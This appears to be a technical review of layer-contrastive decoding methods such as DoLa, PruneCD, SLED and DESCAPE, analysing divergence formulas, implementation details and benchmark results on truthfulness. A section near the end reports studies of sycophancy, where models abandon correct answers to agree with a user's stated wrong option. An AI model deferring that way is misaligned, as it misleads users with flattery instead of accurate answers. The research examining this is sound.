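Some of the flatness may come from software. *PruneCD* ran DoLa on generation tasks using the implementation in Hugging Face's library. Hugging Face now distributes this code separately and says it matches the implementation in library versions before 4.53.0.

Hugging Face's code normalises the hidden state before making the final prediction but not before making the early ones. In Llama models, this normalisation divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight.

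Suppose an early hidden state is a twentieth of the size it would be after normalisation. If we ignore the learned weights, skipping normalisation shrinks logits of 6 and 2 to 0.3 and 0.1, which makes the first token only 1.2 times as likely as the second instead of 55 times. Hidden states tend to grow with depth because each layer adds to them. Without normalisation, the shallowest candidate layer therefore tends to have the flattest prediction, which could help explain why DoLa keeps choosing it.

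Normalisation probably isn't the whole explanation. Dividing every coordinate by the same number can't change the order of the tokens, so it can't account for an overlap of 0.43 out of 25, although the learned weights might. Belrose and colleagues included the normalisation and still found a large bias in GPT-Neo.

Newer models may also do more of their computation in later layers. Wei, Du and colleagues argue in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that recent training recipes and architectures leave less redundancy between layers, which may reduce the chances to stop early. Repeating *PruneCD*'s entropy measurement with normalisation, and again with a tuned lens, would show how much of the flatness comes from the model and how much from the way its early layers are read.

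The code's two departures from the standard JSD formula matter to anyone who reuses its raw values:

- Averaging over the vocabulary divides the result by the number of tokens, so the maximum of a standard JSD would be about 0.000022 for LLaMA-1's 32,000 tokens and 0.0000054 for Llama-3.1's 128,256. Raw values from models with different vocabularies aren't comparable. Chuang and colleagues multiply the JSD values in their figure by 100,000, which would make sense if they averaged too.
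- The reversed KL terms come from the order of arguments in PyTorch's `kl_div` function, which weights by its second argument. The code passes the midpoint there.

The original DoLa release uses its own bundled copy of Hugging Face's library, version 4.28.1, and Chuang and colleagues list LLaMA-1 as the only supported model family, so these details may not apply to the 2023 results. The paper's formula doesn't show whether the early layers were normalised either, because it omits that step for both the early and the final layer.

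### A flat early prediction turns divergence into confidence

If the early prediction gives every token the same probability, the JSD depends only on the final probabilities, not on which tokens have them. Swapping the final probabilities of Seattle and Olympia would leave it unchanged. The table gives values in nats for this case, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. In the first JSD column, ten other tokens share the probability not given to the top token. In the last two columns, the rest of the vocabulary shares it evenly.

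| Final probability of the top token | JSD, rest on ten tokens | JSD, rest spread evenly | Reversed formula, rest spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.075 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.216 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.526 | 2.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.665 | 3.38 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) stays near its maximum when a few plausible tokens share the probability, so it provides almost no information in that case. It rises with the model's confidence when the probability is spread widely. Real predictions fall between these extremes. The reversed formula keeps rising as the model becomes more certain.

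When the early-layer distribution is flat, divergence is also highest for the tokens the model predicts most confidently, although high divergence was meant to mark tokens the model was still processing.

*PruneCD* plots the divergence for a few answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one of them shows this pattern. The question asks to whom Helen Keller dedicated her autobiography, and the model correctly answers Alexander Graham Bell. The plot doesn't state its units, so only the relative sizes matter:

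| Layer | Alexander | Graham | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.55 | 11.61 | 17.70 |
| 24 | 3.39 | 7.64 | 9.98 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whether the answer is right depends mostly on the first token, because "Graham" and "Bell" are easy to predict after "Alexander". Yet at layer 16, the layer DoLa picks, divergence is lowest at "Alexander" and highest at "Bell". At layer 30, only "Alexander" still has any divergence. Detectors built on layers 16 and 30 could therefore flag different tokens in the same name. In another answer, divergence at layer 16 is highest at "es", the end of the word "capes".

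The values at layer 16 range from 4.50 to 24.92 across the plotted answers. If the early predictions were flat, a standard JSD would mostly be near its maximum, so this wide range suggests the plot uses the reversed formula.

### Shared embedding weights

In models such as Gemma-7B that share weights between the input table and the output head, layer 0 mostly repeats the current input token. This happens because the output head scores each token by the dot product of the hidden state and that token's vector.

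In such a model, the layer-0 logit for any token y after an input token x is the dot product of their two vectors. A vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with the others. If all the vectors have length 5 and any two different vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the input token gets a logit of 25 and every other token gets 5. The layer-0 prediction after "capital of" is therefore another "of".

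When layer 0 predicts with near certainty that the current token will repeat, the JSD measures little more than how unlikely that repetition is under the final layer's prediction. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B.

Hugging Face's code checks whether a model shares its weights and, if so, starts the "low" preset at layer 2. It doesn't apply this check to a list of layers the user supplies, so someone who copies the 0, 2, 4 … list from a LLaMA-1 experiment to a model with shared weights will include layer 0 without any warning.

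Leaving out layer 0 may not be enough, because the input token's vector stays in the running total in later layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older open models with shared weights, the plain readout's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. GPT-2 also shares its weights, but the plain readout works reasonably well there, so sharing doesn't always cause this problem.

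### Removing layers instead of stopping early

Because *PruneCD*'s weakened model still runs its last layers, the output head receives roughly the kind of hidden state it learned to read. The score for each token is:

score(x) = ln Q(x) − λ ln P_pruned(x)

Here λ sets the strength of the subtraction. To choose which layers to skip, the developers first halve the number of candidates by keeping only the layers whose removal harms the model's fluency least. They then remove one candidate at a time, measure how far MC1 falls on validation questions from TruthfulQA, and skip the layers whose removal lowers it most. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they skip between three and eight layers. Testing layers one at a time takes at most 32 runs, compared with 35,960 for testing every combination of four.

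These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.0 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
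| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

The large gain on open-ended TruthfulQA comes partly from how answers are scored. The pruned contrast often makes the model write "I have no comment" and then explain why it is uncertain, which earns full marks for both truth and information. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the model must recall a specific fact, the gains over ordinary decoding are only 0.5 and 0.6 points. Accuracy on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic reasoning, rose by 4.3 points.

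Smaller models also improved on most tests. GSM8K scores rose by 4.6 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 3.2 in the 1B version. But in the 1B model, the share of truthful open-ended answers fell from 73.4% to 66.5%, and the combined score rose only because the answers were more informative. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the combined score rose from 59.8% to 77.3% and the GSM8K score from 51.6% to 54.1%, but the MC2 score fell from 65.1% to 60.4%.

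PruneCD beats DoLa on every row of the table, but the two methods differ in how strongly they subtract the weaker prediction as well as in where it comes from. PruneCD tunes the strength, λ, using values of 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA and 0.1 to 0.3 on the other question-answering tasks, while DoLa always subtracts at full strength. With λ fixed at 0.2 and the number of skipped layers chosen only on TruthfulQA, PruneCD still scored 81.4% on GSM8K, but its lead over ordinary decoding on StrategyQA shrank to 0.2 points. Giving DoLa the same adjustable λ would show how much of PruneCD's advantage comes from the source of its weaker prediction.

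Skipping layers had already helped with another mismatch, in which the early and final predictions can be in different languages. Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, found that this mismatch makes DoLa work poorly on non-English tasks. If an early layer favours "London" and the final layer "Londres", the JSD is high even though both words name the same city.

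## Do better benchmark scores show that the divergence tracks truth?

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues reported large benchmark gains for DoLa on LLaMA-1. Later results on instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, are much less favourable.

### The gains on LLaMA-1

On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 25.6 to 32.2, its MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8 and its MC3 from 19.2 to 32.1. On FACTOR, six of the eight scores across the four LLaMA sizes rose by 1.4 to 3.7 points, and the other two rose by less than a point. When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the share that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 points. That share rose by 19 points for MPT-7B, which comes from a different developer.

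In the three larger LLaMA models, DoLa raised the multiple-choice score MC3 by 10 to 14 points but hardly changed MC1 (+0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points). With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-65B ranked the best answer above all the false ones on 30.8% of questions (MC1), and it ranked an average of 22.7% of the true answers above all the false ones (MC3). With DoLa, the figures were 31.1% and 34.3%. The MC3 gain therefore came mainly from true answers other than the best one.

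### The missing softmax

Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's final softmax for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and only there, because the scores were higher without it:

| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with the final softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without it | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

Half of the MC2 gain and nearly a third of the MC3 gain disappear when the softmax is restored.

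One possible reason is answer length. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. With the softmax, each token's score is a log-probability, which is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. Without it, each token's score is a raw log ratio, which is positive whenever the token became more probable between the two layers. If every token tripled in probability, a five-token answer would score 5.5 and a ten-token answer 11.0. Leaving out the softmax therefore favours longer answers when their tokens became more probable, which would raise the benchmark scores if TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer than its false ones.

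The plausibility constraint also works differently in multiple choice. The text of each answer is fixed, so tokens that fail the constraint can't be excluded, and Chuang and colleagues give each one a score of −1,000 instead. This penalty is so large that if two answers contain different numbers of these tokens, the answer with fewer almost always scores higher, whatever the log ratios are.

### Fewer refusals

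The open-ended results depend partly on how often the model declined to answer. The last column below is calculated from the others by assuming that every refusal counted as truthful.

| Model | Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | Refused | True share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 28.3 |
| 7B | DoLa | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 | 0.6 | 41.8 |
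| 13B | Ordinary | 38.8 | 93.6 | 32.4 | 6.7 | 34.4 |
| 13B | DoLa | 48.8 | 94.9 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 47.7 |
| 33B | Ordinary | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 39.4 |
| 33B | DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 | 52.5 |
| 65B | Ordinary | 50.2 | 84.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| 65B | DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 | 52.0 |

DoLa raised LLaMA-33B's combined score by 17.4 points, the largest gain of the four models, but it also raised the model's share of false answers from 37.5% to 43.6%. Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improves truthfulness, but it did so for only three of the four models. LLaMA-33B refused to answer far less often with DoLa. For example, it had answered a question about the effects of red shoes with "I have no comment", but with DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide.

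Fewer refusals don't explain the whole gain, though. In all four models, the share of attempted questions answered truthfully rose by 13 to 14 points. LLaMA-33B answered 24% of all questions truthfully without DoLa and 48% with it. If it had attempted as many questions as it did with DoLa but kept its old success rate, it would have reached about 36%, so roughly half of the improvement came from answering more often and half from answering more accurately. This split is approximate because the newly attempted questions may be harder or easier than the rest. LLaMA-7B rarely refused with or without DoLa, so refusals can't account for much of its gain.

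Subtracting a smaller model's predictions instead of an early layer's had the opposite effect on refusals. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B's predictions from LLaMA-33B's, the larger model refused 62.7% of the questions, and its truthful share rose to 81.5%. They suspect this happened because the prompt suggests "I have no comment" as a reply and the larger model is better at following instructions. The subtraction favors whatever the weaker prediction lacks, which here was probably instruction-following.

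*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Strengthening the contrastive subtraction from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the share of informative answers from 76% to 42%, while the share of truthful answers stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend. Most of these settings were tested on only 50 questions each, but the drop in informative answers is large.

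### Models that get worse

DoLa lowered every score that Chuang and colleagues measured on GPT-2 Medium. The model's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR's news items and from 31.6% to 20.9% on its Wikipedia items. Guessing would score 25%. With nearly 3,000 Wikipedia items, 20.9% is more than five standard errors below that. So the contrast made the model rank true sentences below false ones more often than chance would, which added noise alone would not do.

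Chuang and colleagues blame the model's small size, but size alone can't explain the later results. In the revised SLED paper, Zhang and colleagues report that DoLa cut the FACTOR score of Gemma-3-4B-PT, a Google model about 12 times the size of GPT-2 Medium, from 58.78% to 9.25%. Yet when Sakai and colleagues excluded layer 0, DoLa raised the score of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B from 56.5% to 61.6% on the Wikipedia items.

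Layer 0 is a plausible cause, as it is for Gemma-7B, because Zhang and colleagues again let DoLa choose from all the layers before the last. GPT-2 shares its input and output weights, so the same problem may have contributed to its collapse. Rerunning both models with layer 0 excluded from DoLa's choices would show how much it lowers their scores.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SLED on Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. SLED usually raised the scores, while DoLa often lowered them. On FACTOR, SLED raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 41.12% to 55.31%. SLED's developers ran DoLa themselves, in a setting that DoLa's developers don't recommend, so the results support SLED more strongly than they count against DoLa.

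The starting score for gpt-oss-20b is odd, given that LLaMA-7B, a much weaker model, scored about 58% on FACTOR in 2023. Training for chat and reasoning may have made gpt-oss-20b worse at assigning probabilities to ordinary prose, which is all that FACTOR measures. If so, SLED may be partly correcting those probabilities rather than recovering facts that the model would otherwise get wrong in conversation.

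### Tests on instruction-tuned models

Sun tried seven DoLa settings on 200 open-ended TruthfulQA questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With each setting, 58.0% to 60.0% of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 61.0% for ordinary decoding. The differences are only two to six questions, too few to show that DoLa does harm, but DoLa produced nothing like its 12-to-17-point gains on LLaMA-1. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score to 73.0%, so the model had room to improve. Sun had to reimplement DoLa because the official code doesn't run on Llama-3, and differences between the two versions may have affected the results.

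In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran DoLa and SLED on three instruction-tuned models. Their benchmarks include FreshQA, whose answers can change over time, and FActScore, which checks individual claims in generated biographies. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA, truthful | TruthfulQA, both | FreshQA, strict | FActScore | TriviaQA, F1 | Natural Questions, F1 |
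|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 62.9 | 44.4 | 30.0 | 47.1 | 54.6 | 25.2 |
| | DoLa | 57.2 | 39.3 | 16.8 | 47.3 | 49.4 | 21.6 |
| | SLED | 57.1 | 42.5 | 15.7 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Ordinary | 66.3 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 54.4 | 14.9 |
| | DoLa | 65.9 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 14.7 |
| | SLED | 65.7 | 43.3 | 20.5 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 65.0 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 40.7 | 56.0 | 22.9 |
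| | DoLa | 58.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 28.6 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| | SLED | 64.2 | 41.7 | 22.0 | 39.1 | 52.6 | 20.9 |

DoLa beat ordinary decoding in only 2 of the 18 comparisons, and SLED in 4. Both lowered the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA for all three models. On FActScore, which comes closest to testing for invented names and dates, DoLa barely changed Llama's score, slightly lowered Mistral's and lowered Qwen's by 12 points. Ryu and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had no particular reason to tune DoLa and SLED carefully. But *PruneCD*, which also promotes a rival method, reports that DoLa made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less truthful on TruthfulQA.

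Whether DoLa appears to improve accuracy can depend on the scoring rule. On TriviaQA, DoLa raised Llama's exact-match score from 35.7% to 47.3%, even though F1 fell. Exact match marks a correct name inside a longer sentence as wrong, so DoLa probably made the answers shorter without making them more accurate.

Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Sun had several models score the same stored answers from ordinary decoding. Llama-3.3-70B passed 61.1% of them and GPT-6 Astra passed 39.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its answers raised the score by 3.1 points when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge and lowered it by 3.9 when GPT-6 Astra was. Sun didn't rejudge the DoLa answers, but a gain of a few points from any decoding method could depend on the judge in the same way.

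If contrasting layers brought a model's probabilities closer to the truth, those probabilities should also better predict which answers are wrong. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) compared how well they do this under different decoding methods. For one model on TriviaQA, DoLa made little difference, but SLED made the probabilities much worse at predicting errors. The probability of the whole answer scored 62.97 with ordinary decoding, 61.15 with DoLa and −12.68 with SLED (higher is better). A second measure, based on the entropy of the individual predictions, stayed at about 49 with DoLa and dropped to 7.80 with SLED.

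### Why a gain isn't evidence of a signal

Suppose a model writes 1,000 names and dates, all at positions with high divergence, and gets 700 right. DoLa changes 100 of these tokens, correcting 60 errors and introducing 40 new ones, so accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. But if the JSD values had the same distribution over the 700 right tokens and the 300 wrong ones, the JSD would have an AUROC of 0.5 as an error detector. The improvement came from the log ratios, which were higher for the true candidate slightly more often than for the false one.

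The divergence could also track truth without improving benchmark scores. Suppose the JSD were high at every invented date and low at every real one, which would make it a perfect detector. If the model had never learned the real dates, DoLa would have no correct candidate to promote, and accuracy wouldn't improve.

In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-33B was asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. It answered July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and August 2, 1776, the correct date, with DoLa. But wherever the model has to choose between "July" and "August", the JSD value is the same for both words.

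### Other explanations for the gains

Several explanations for DoLa's gains don't require the divergence to track truth, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa spreads the answers' scores further apart | MC2 changes, but rankings and greedy answers don't | MC2 rose most in all four LLaMA-1 models, but MC3 and open-ended answers improved too |
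| The model refuses less often | The informative share rises, and nothing changes where the model can't refuse | Explains part of the gain in LLaMA-33B, but not the gains on FACTOR |
| DoLa penalises generic answers | Gains where the false answer is a popular one, and little or no gain on plain recall | Fits the large gains on TruthfulQA and the lower F1 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, although those results come from different models |

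DoLa does sharpen scores. In LLaMA-33B, Sakai and colleagues found that the true answers' scores varied more under DoLa than under any of their attention-based rules, with a standard deviation of 31.3 compared with 17.5 to 23.6. But sharper scores can't explain a change in which answer ranks first.

The penalty on generic answers looks more promising. Early layers tend to predict common words, so dividing by their probabilities favors rarer ones. TruthfulQA's false answers are things that people often write, such as that the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4. A method that only avoided the most familiar phrasing would do well on the benchmark without retrieving any more facts.

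The results with layer 0 support this explanation. Subtracting that layer alone gave most of DoLa's MC3 gain on TruthfulQA, although its predictions reflect little more than which words commonly follow which. An easy further test would be to subtract a table of word-pair frequencies instead. If the gain survived, most of it would not depend on how the model processes facts.

### What controls found in image models

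Researchers have tested the same kind of inference more directly in models that describe images. Their methods subtract the prediction a model makes when given a degraded input, such as a noisy picture, in the hope of keeping the model from mentioning objects that aren't there.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, studied yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On one dataset, subtracting the model's output for a noisy copy of the picture from its output for the original raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. It also raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, when the correct share was 50%. On another dataset, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. The method raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Instructing the model to answer "yes" whenever possible produced gains comparable to those of contrastive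 methods like this one.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took the questions that a model had answered "yes" and measured whether the correction pushed harder against the wrong answers than the right ones. For the noisy-picture method, the AUROC was 0.523, which is indistinguishable from chance. Two other methods reached 0.639 and 0.691, but the correctness of the answer explained less than 3% of the variation in their corrections. In captioning, replacing the correction with random noise of similar size left the scores unchanged or improved them.

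Both groups also found that the plausibility constraint produced much of the improvement under random sampling. The constraint removes unlikely tokens, which makes sampling behave more like always taking the most likely one. That can't explain most of DoLa's open-ended results, because Chuang and colleagues already took the most likely token on TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K. It could have contributed to their chatbot test, which used sampling and GPT-4 as the judge. When they told GPT-4 to ignore factual accuracy and rate only grammar and coherence, DoLa still scored higher in three of the four models.

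These methods degrade the input instead of reading an early layer, so their failures don't prove that DoLa's correction is equally uninformative. But the same controls would be easy to run on DoLa. Chuang and colleagues' random-layer test changed which layer DoLa subtracted, though it still subtracted a real prediction. Replacing the log ratios with random numbers of the same spread would test whether their content matters.

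### A method that penalises large log ratios

Ryu and colleagues treat a similar quantity in almost the opposite way in their own method, DESCAPE. They switch off the feedforward steps in a span of layers (12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B) and measure how much less likely each token becomes. As in DoLa, the result is a log ratio between a full and a weakened prediction. The ratio was high for names, numbers and answers and close to zero for function words, but it also spiked more often at hallucinated tokens than at others.

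DESCAPE therefore gives a bonus to tokens with moderate values and a penalty to those with very high ones. In the illustration, the model was about to write "Finland" when the right answer was "Estonia". "Finland" had an unusually high value, and the penalty let "Estonia" score higher. DoLa has no upper limit, so among the plausible tokens, the one with the largest log ratio always gets the highest score before any repetition penalty.

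DESCAPE raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 1.8 to 4.1 points in all three models, and raised Llama's FActScore from 47.1 to 67.2. Other results were mixed, and Llama's exact-match score on Natural Questions fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. The two methods weaken the model differently, so their log ratios aren't interchangeable. But one rewards the largest ratios and the other penalises them, and both have produced gains on TruthfulQA. Benchmark gains therefore can't even establish whether a large change between predictions should count for or against a token.

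## How do the layers behave when the model is wrong?

DoLa and DESCAPE rest on opposite assumptions about what a large change in a token's probability means. Since 2023, several groups have studied this question more directly by examining models' layers as the models give right and wrong answers. Their results conflict, partly because the groups examined the layers in different ways.

### Two opposite expectations

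On the account of Chuang and colleagues, late change may mean that the model is adding knowledge, so high divergence should accompany successful recall.

Other researchers treat late change as a kind of hesitation, so they see high divergence as a warning that the answer may be wrong. *SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares it to people making more mistakes when they are unsure. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucinations mostly start in the deeper layers.

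Both views could be right about some answers:

| Case | Example | Answer | Expected divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact recalled late | The year Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize | Right | High |
| Common fact settled early | The capital of France | Right | Low |
| Guess that shifts late | An invented birth date for an obscure person | Wrong | High |
| Popular misconception settled early | Coughing can stop a heart attack | Wrong | Low |

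Only the Soyinka example comes from a measurement. The others illustrate what could happen.

If all four cases occur, how well divergence detects errors depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, made up of 30 rare facts, 40 common facts, 20 late guesses and 10 misconceptions. Divergence is high for 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 30 of the 70 right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. Now suppose a different set of questions produces 50 rare facts, 20 common facts, 10 late guesses and 20 misconceptions. The model still gets 70 right, but divergence is high for only 10 of the 30 wrong answers and for 50 of the right ones. The AUROC falls to 0.31, because answers with high divergence are now more likely to be correct than answers with low divergence.

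### The same divergence for a correction and a new error

In the Washington example, the late shift towards Olympia improves the prediction if the question asks for the state's capital, but worsens it if the question asks for the largest city, Seattle. The JSD is 0.077 nats in both cases.

The JSD doesn't even show whether the model's top answer changed. Suppose Seattle's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, Olympia's rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the rest stays at 0.1. The top answer changes from Seattle to Olympia, which corrects an error on one question and introduces one on the other. Yet the JSD is only 0.051, lower than in the first example, where Seattle remained the top answer.

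### When the prompt contains false examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. The labels were all correct in one version and consistently wrong in another, where, for instance, every vegetable was labelled "sport". They tested 11 models, including GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 14 datasets covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They ran 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, with up to 40 examples per prompt for most models.

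The researchers used the model's own output head to read predictions from its early layers. At first, accuracy was similar whether the prompt contained correct or false examples. After what they call a critical layer, it rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

They also switched off the layers above a chosen depth. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

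| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The improvement with false labels is large only in GPT-J, and in the other two models it could be due to chance. But Halawi and colleagues also report that Llama-2-7B's predictions at layer 19 beat the full model's on all 14 datasets, so the effect isn't unique to GPT-J.

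Much of the loss in accuracy came from attention heads in the late layers that copied false labels from similar examples earlier in the prompt. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J closed, on average, 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones. So the late layers were adding false information in this case, much as Chuang and colleagues supposed that late layers add factual information.

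The experiment is a limited guide to fabricated tokens. The errors came from the prompt rather than a gap in the model's knowledge, and the answers were category labels rather than names or dates. Halawi and colleagues also measured accuracy at each layer, not JSD.

### When the user states a wrong opinion

More recent studies replaced the false examples with a user who states a wrong opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence naming a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice exam questions. Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average.

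When the opinion was present, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's preferences with and without the opinion separated at around layers 16 to 19. Despite the paper's title, the layers didn't show the model reaching the right answer and then dropping it. In GPT-J, by contrast, accuracy with false examples was higher in the middle layers than at the final layer.

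*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model on science questions that it answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. With probability measured over only the four answer letters, each letter stayed at about 0.25 until layer 16. After that, the right letter's probability rose sharply when the user gave no opinion, and the wrong letter's probability rose sharply when the user had named it.

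Divergence could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the early layer gives each of four answer letters a probability of 0.25, and the final layer gives one letter 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two layers is 0.20 nats whether the letter with 0.85 is right or wrong.

The cause of the error was also present before the early predictions showed it. Chen and colleagues took the hidden state at one layer from the run without an opinion and inserted it into the run with one. If this restored the right answer, the replaced state must have been carrying the opinion's influence. The effect began at around layer 12, several layers before the predictions favoured any letter. So a layer can contribute to an error while its own prediction still favours no answer.

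### Errors about facts the model has learned

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, addressed the problem of invented names more directly. They wrote several versions of each factual question, more than 30,000 prompts in total, and looked for facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. Because both prompts ask about the same fact, a difference in how the layers behave can't be due only to how obscure the fact is.

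For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

With the plain readout, right answers emerged in the middle to later layers, while wrong ones became visible only in the last two. That fits the idea that a late change in the prediction is a warning sign. With the tuned lens, right answers mostly emerged around layer 20, but wrong ones were visible earlier, in some cases from the first layer. Whether wrong answers appear before or after right ones in this experiment therefore depends on the readout, and nearly all work on layer-contrastive decoding uses the plain readout.

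Wrong answers may appear early under the tuned lens because some begin with a common word such as "not", which the lens tends to predict when a layer contains little useful information. Jiang and colleagues tracked only the first token of each output. When they sorted about 200 errors by hand, just over half named a wrong entity, and the rest were expressions of uncertainty, like the Barrow answer, or irrelevant text.

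Jiang and colleagues also tracked the right answer through the layers on prompts the model got wrong. At its best layer, the right answer ranked first in about 31% of these cases on average, compared with 78% when the model answered correctly. Most of the failures therefore look like failed recall, with no correct answer for later layers to overturn. In some cases, the right answer emerged but was then overtaken, partly because of the feedforward steps near the end of the model.

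When a model fails to recall a fact, divergence can be high or low, depending on the layer at which the wrong answer appears. In most of these cases, the correct answer is not the top prediction at any layer, which is a problem for any method that tries to recover it from earlier layers.

### Later tests of the same idea

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, extended this work to five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo, and 11 multiple-choice datasets. Using the tuned lens, they found that the probability of the chosen answer rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. The main difference was that wrong answers reached a lower probability after the rise.

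They also recorded the layer after which the top answer stopped changing. Some datasets came in several versions, giving 85 combinations of model and test. In 81 of these, wrong answers settled later than right ones on average. The correlation was below 0.3 in 58 of them, though, and never above 0.484. (The text of the paper describes the correlations as slightly weaker and more consistently positive than its own table does.)

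This modestly supports treating late change as a warning of error, but late change may just reflect low confidence. If the final layer gives two options probabilities of 0.35 and 0.33, a small update near the end can reverse their order, but not if they have 0.9 and 0.05. A measure of late change would then mostly repeat what the final probabilities already show. The answers were also single letters chosen from a list, so the models never had to produce a name or a date.

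In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to open factual questions. To avoid the problem with "not clear", they used Google's Gemini 2.5 to keep only wrong answers that named a fact and to mark where each one ended. The first token of a longer name needed more layers than a one-token answer when the answer was right, but not when it was wrong. They suggest that producing a wrong fact may take less computation, which would make some fabricated names settle unusually early. They present this as a question for further research and don't test whether early settling could identify errors.

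Some errors may occur without a late change in the model's predictions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the final predictions of nine Qwen and Llama models with between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, the model had given the right answer a total probability of at least 0.2 at the point where it chose. Often that probability was split between different ways of starting the same name, such as "Saint" and "St", so a wrong answer with only one likely first token had a higher probability than any of them. Such a split can occur with either high or low divergence, because divergence measures how predictions change between layers rather than how the final probabilities are divided.

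### Models that describe images

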